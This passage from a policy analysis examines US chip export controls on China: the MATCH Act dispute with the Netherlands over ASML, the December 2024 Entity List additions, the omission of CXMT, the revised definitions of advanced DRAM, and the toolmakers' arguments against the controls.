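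The 150-day deadline is tight for Japan and the Netherlands, which often take longer to match a US rule. Chinese buyers took advantage of the four-week grace period for HBM, and they could use this much longer one to order spare parts, which are easier to stockpile than lithography machines.

Negotiators in Congress have since softened the bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that an earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but the later one would require them to get US permission. The size of the concession depends on how BIS would judge the applications, since a licence requirement can amount to a ban, as it does for HBM.

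By June, Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice in a short time to discuss the bill. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, sounded mainly irritated after one meeting, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In July, supporters of the bill moved to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two measures on AI chips. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

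The Dutch government stepped up its campaign against the MATCH Act in November. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the government objected because of sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. It also sought support in Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten, standing beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, called the restrictions "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*).

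The economic objection is somewhat weaker than it was. In 2024 China supplied more than a third of ASML's revenue, but ASML has told investors to expect about 20% in 2026, Faisal reports. If the bill is limited to immersion machines and support for equipment already in China, it would put only part of that revenue at risk. Even so, a fifth of revenue is a lot for a company so important to the Dutch economy, and servicing machines earns money for years after they are sold.

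The sovereignty objection is largely about who decides on sales of the immersion machines, which already require Dutch licences, rather than about ASML's revenue. Dutch officials can approve a sale to a Chinese factory that makes older chips, but the bill's supporters do not trust that the machine will be used only for those. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports a different argument, the parliament's warning that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect. This could happen if ASML had less to spend on research, or if Chinese factories that can no longer buy its machines invested in Chinese ones. But ASML's continued sales to China have not prevented the country from funding its own tool industry.

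These appeals had not changed the minds of the MATCH Act's main backers by early December. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the Act in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and he gave it on 3 December. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress. The Act was still not law on 7 December, and Sjoerdsma was making an urgent trip to Washington that week to try to stop it, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026).

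## The blacklisted companies and the objections of US toolmakers

Suppliers need a licence to sell companies on the Entity List anything subject to US export law, including ordinary parts that most other Chinese companies can buy freely. When BIS added 140 names on 2 December 2024, critics who wanted tougher controls complained that it had been too lenient with the two companies most likely to make HBM in China. American toolmakers objected to losing customers that had paid them billions of dollars.

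### The 140 additions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) gives the reasons for the listings. Nine of the newly listed companies became Footnote 5 companies, so suppliers also need a US licence to ship them many foreign-made tools.

| Reason for listing | Companies | Number | Footnote 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to develop or make chips for military use | Toolmakers and suppliers such as Naura, Piotech and ACM Research (Shanghai), with many subsidiaries | 110 | 0 |
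| Risk of helping Huawei obtain Chinese-made advanced-node chips | The chipmakers SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En, the toolmaker SiCarrier and six others | 10 | 3 |
| Developing lithography technology with advanced factories | Dongfang Jingyuan and six others | 7 | 0 |
| Research on advanced-node chips, or buying US tools that could help listed factories make them | The Chinese Academy of Sciences' microelectronics institute, Zhangjiang Laboratory and three others | 5 | 5 |
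| Risk of passing US goods to other listed companies | Huafeng Test & Control and three others | 4 | 0 |
| Helping China to buy foreign chipmakers and move them to China | JAC Capital, Wise Road Capital and Wingtech | 3 | 0 |
| Risk of becoming involved in advanced-node chips | The memory maker XMC | 1 | 1 |

BIS also gave Footnote 5 status to seven companies already on the list. They include SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker and the manufacturer of Huawei's processors, and three of its subsidiaries. Most of the newly listed companies are Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. A toolmaker like Naura mainly loses access to American components for the machines it builds.

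The effect of a listing depends on how BIS treats licence applications. When BIS put SMIC on the list in 2020, it said it would refuse only tools needed specifically for the most advanced chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned. The approved tools were probably for older chips. In December 2024 BIS changed SMIC's terms to a presumption of denial, except for supplies to its older factories, which use smaller wafers. Nearly all the newly listed companies received a presumption of denial from the start.

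### Why BIS named companies

Since October 2022 BIS had barred American companies from knowingly supplying almost any goods or services to Chinese factories that made advanced-node chips. In theory this ban already covered most of the activities for which BIS listed the new companies, but exporters broke it only if they knew what the factory was making, and buyers lied about that. SMIC used shell companies, and it also bought tools for a 28-nanometre production line and used them to make 7-nanometre chips, according to SemiAnalysis analysts quoted by CSIS. If the buyer is on the Entity List, however, the exporter needs a licence whatever the tool is for.

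The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that commenters on its earlier rules had asked it to identify the factories publicly. Allen adds that a list of names helps the Dutch and Japanese governments, which have fewer officials to work out what a buyer intends. A public list also leaves less room for BIS's advisory opinions, usually unpublished letters in which it can decide, for example, that a factory does not make advanced-node chips. Industry sources told CSIS that these letters had greatly expanded legal tool sales to China.

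A list misses any company that BIS has not found. YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, went on the list in December 2022, but industry sources told CSIS that its network could still get most American equipment through shell companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants country-wide controls partly because Chinese companies can help one another evade a list without being formally linked.

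Its figures on ASML offer some support, because they show that a country-wide restriction stopped sales of the models it covered. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's better immersion machines for all of China in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and 2100i, fell to zero. Orders for the weaker NXT:1980i, which at first needed a US licence only if it was going to certain advanced factories, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Some of that increase must have come from buyers who could no longer get the better machines, and the figures do not show how many of the 1980is were used to make advanced chips.

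### CXMT's omission

CXMT was the most notable company left off the list. CSIS judged it one of only two Chinese companies with a credible path to producing advanced HBM. Allen saw little point in denying China foreign HBM while selling CXMT the machines to make HBM itself.

Allen attributes the omission to commercial interests. CXMT's capacity had reportedly grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, and it was aiming for 300,000. That expansion meant huge orders for tools, which the industry did not want to lose. According to an unconfirmed DigiTimes Asia report, the Japanese government argued forcefully against listing CXMT. Allen suggests that Japan may have said it would keep licensing its own companies' sales to CXMT whatever Washington did. In that case, a listing would have taken orders from American toolmakers and left Tokyo Electron free to fill them.

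This is plausible, but the evidence for Japanese pressure is one report based on sources in China's chip supply chain. Japanese pressure is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the US government had itself been licensing American tool sales to CXMT.

CXMT still faced some restrictions. The ban on knowingly supplying advanced-node factories applied to it like any other company, and the December rules extended the China-wide controls to some of the tools used to make HBM's vertical connections. How much the ban restricted CXMT depended on which of its factories counted as advanced, and BIS had just changed that definition.

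### The definition of advanced DRAM

In October 2022 BIS defined advanced DRAM as memory with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less (half the distance between neighbouring lines in the chip's pattern). In December 2024 it replaced this definition with one based on measurements of the finished chip. DRAM now counted as advanced if each memory cell, which stores one bit, was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

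BIS took these numbers from an industry roadmap, which gives the theoretical size of a cell at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres. A standard DRAM cell covers six squares whose sides equal the half-pitch, so its area is 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres. Real chips of that generation have larger cells and store less in the same area. A factory could therefore make the kind of DRAM that BIS had meant to control since 2022 and still fall outside the new definition.

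BIS corrected the mistake in January 2025. It raised the cell-area limit by about a third, to 0.0026 square micrometres, and lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. The two limits are roughly consistent. Cells of 0.0026 square micrometres would give 0.385 gigabits per square millimetre if they filled the whole chip, but wiring and control circuits take up much of the space. A chip with cells of 0.0023 square micrometres and a density of 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre now counts as advanced, though it would have been ordinary memory under the December definition. DRAM also counts as advanced if a die has more than 3,000 of the vertical connections used in HBM.

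The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) acknowledged that the new limits covered DRAM factories that the December definition had missed. Exporters had to comply with the December definition from 31 December and with the corrected one from 31 January.

The January rule also narrowed the gap left by CXMT's omission. BIS extended the Footnote 5 tool rule to any factory in China that makes advanced-node logic chips or DRAM, whether or not its owner is on the Entity List. A South Korean company may therefore need a US licence to supply a tool that it knows CXMT will use in such a factory. Tools shipped from Japan and the Netherlands remain exempt.

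But the extension applies only if the seller knows about the advanced production, and BIS had listed other companies because sellers often didn't know, or said they didn't. In October 2025 the House committee was still asking BIS to add CXMT to the list. A listing might not be enough, since a sister company in Beijing that was on none of the US lists bought from all five big toolmakers.

### XMC and the exception for older tools

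XMC (Wuhan Xinxin Semiconductor Manufacturing) is a subsidiary of YMTC. CSIS described it as Huawei's main partner for making HBM and perhaps the most important company through which YMTC's network had obtained American tools. BIS made it a Footnote 5 company but also created an exception, called Restricted Fabrication Facility, that lets exporters send it some older tools without a licence.

The exception excludes the most advanced tools, as well as others that BIS considers important for advanced production even though factories also use them for older chips. Exporters must notify BIS of what they ship and may not use the exception if they know that XMC will use the tool to make advanced-node chips.

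Allen accepts that XMC was worse off than when it was not on the Entity List, but doubts the exception would stop XMC from buying a large quantity of equipment for older chips and later using it for HBM. BIS would find out only after the tools had arrived. Allen also expected toolmakers to ask for the same exception for every factory BIS listed in future.

The exception leaves out so many useful tools that XMC could not equip a complete HBM line under it. The greater danger is that XMC could buy the simpler machines legally and get the rest from Chinese suppliers or through intermediaries. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late 2026, so if XMC has tried this, it has not yet made much difference.

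### The toolmakers' plea

In spring 2024, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA asked the Biden administration not to cut off three Chinese companies that it linked to Huawei. They said they had already earned $6 billion from the three and planned to sell them billions more, two officials recalled in The Straits Times' *How US tech firms fought govt rules to keep selling to China* (2024). The argument stunned officials, who regarded the sales as a threat to national security, and the administration rejected it in the December rules.

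The three were probably SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En, the only chipmakers that BIS listed that month for their links to Huawei. According to the House committee, all three were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five big toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. If they were the companies in question, the toolmakers won a small concession, because BIS promised to consider applications to sell less advanced tools to SwaySure and Pengxinxu case by case.

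The $6 billion shows how much the toolmakers stood to lose, and it helps explain why officials wanted to act. A state-owned investment company in Shenzhen owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu, as well as SiCarrier, which is trying to replace foreign toolmakers. The American companies were therefore equipping factories whose owner had a strong interest in learning from their machines and eventually doing without them.

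### Foreign rivals and substitute buyers

The toolmakers also complain that when Washington stops them from selling to a Chinese company, foreign rivals take the orders. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales figures from all five companies that bear on this. In 2024 the three American companies together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The two foreign companies' combined sales to them had more than tripled since 2022, while the Americans' had fallen by 56%. (An endnote in the same report instead has the American sales growing by 16% over two years, but even on that figure the Americans fell far behind.)

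These numbers overstate how much business changed hands. The US lists grew during the period, so a foreign company that sold the same amount to YMTC every year would appear to have increased its restricted sales once YMTC was listed. The American companies do not compete with ASML in lithography, its main business, so they could not have won most of its $2.98 billion in sales. Tokyo Electron competes with them directly, so its sales are better evidence for the complaint, but the committee did not show which of Tokyo Electron's orders an American company would otherwise have won.

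In early 2025, after the December listings, Tokyo Electron's and ASML's sales to restricted companies were above their 2022 level but below that of 2024, so the first figures do not show another jump. The data end in March and April, which is too soon to tell whether the two companies were holding back or just postponing deliveries.

American companies also found other buyers in China. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a US list fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all the companies that would be listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The second group includes the first, so Lam's sales to companies that Washington had not yet listed must have grown from about a tenth of its Chinese revenue to about half.

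The committee concluded that Lam may have shifted sales from listed companies to others taking over their role, many of which BIS listed in December 2024. It did not accuse Lam of breaking any law. The figures could also mean that the newer factories were expanding and therefore buying the most tools. Either way, Lam had more than made up for its lost sales to listed companies by selling to others in China, and the December listings took away some of its most valuable replacement customers.

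### Lost revenue and research

Toolmakers' most far-reaching argument is that sales to China pay for research, so losing them would weaken the American lead. Allen tested this in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* in November 2024. The three American companies' revenue had grown faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, even as the controls got stricter. The controls could therefore hardly have deprived the companies' research of Chinese money up to that point.

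Chinese customers may have made some of those purchases earlier than they otherwise would have. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they had not yet absorbed everything they had ordered. Some toolmakers gave the House committee another reason for the surge, saying that customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, so the companies shipped backlogged orders to China instead. If this is right, Chinese demand helped make up for weak sales elsewhere that year, and the December listings made it harder for the companies to rely on it again.

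Orders from other countries are more likely to replace lost Chinese orders for tools that make advanced chips than for tools that make older ones. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told analysts in 2022 that it "doesn't matter that much" whether customers invest in China, because they would build the capacity somewhere else. ASML's finance chief said much the same in July 2024. These remarks are in tension with the plea that KLA and its American rivals made in Washington, but they are convincing mainly for advanced chips. CSIS notes that companies outside China are reluctant to build factories for older chips because they fear Chinese overcapacity. A toolmaker that loses a Chinese order for such a factory may not find another buyer.

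The controls more clearly hurt toolmaking in the United States. In 2016 the American companies' sales of chipmaking tools to China were about 1.1 times the value of all such tools shipped there from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because the companies had shifted production to plants abroad. They had already built up their factories in Singapore and Malaysia before the December rule on foreign-made tools.

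Toolmakers could also lose business to Chinese competitors. China planned to replace foreign tools long before the recent controls, and it set targets for doing so in 2015. In 2023 its own toolmakers still supplied only about 10% to 15% of the equipment bought in China. But controls made Chinese chipmakers more interested in domestic tools. In 2019, when no significant US controls applied to YMTC, the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working on removing American technology because they feared what Washington might do next.

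Allen answers with a deliberately extreme comparison. If the United States sold China nuclear submarines, the revenue would pay for American research too, but China would take the submarines apart and learn far more from them. The comparison is fair for machines that Chinese companies cannot yet build. It is much less fair for older tools that Naura or another Chinese company already makes well, since refusing to sell those mostly gives the order to a Chinese rival. Even under the China-wide ban that the House committee proposed for a broad range of tools, BIS could license a sale if a Chinese company was already making a substantial quantity of comparable machines.
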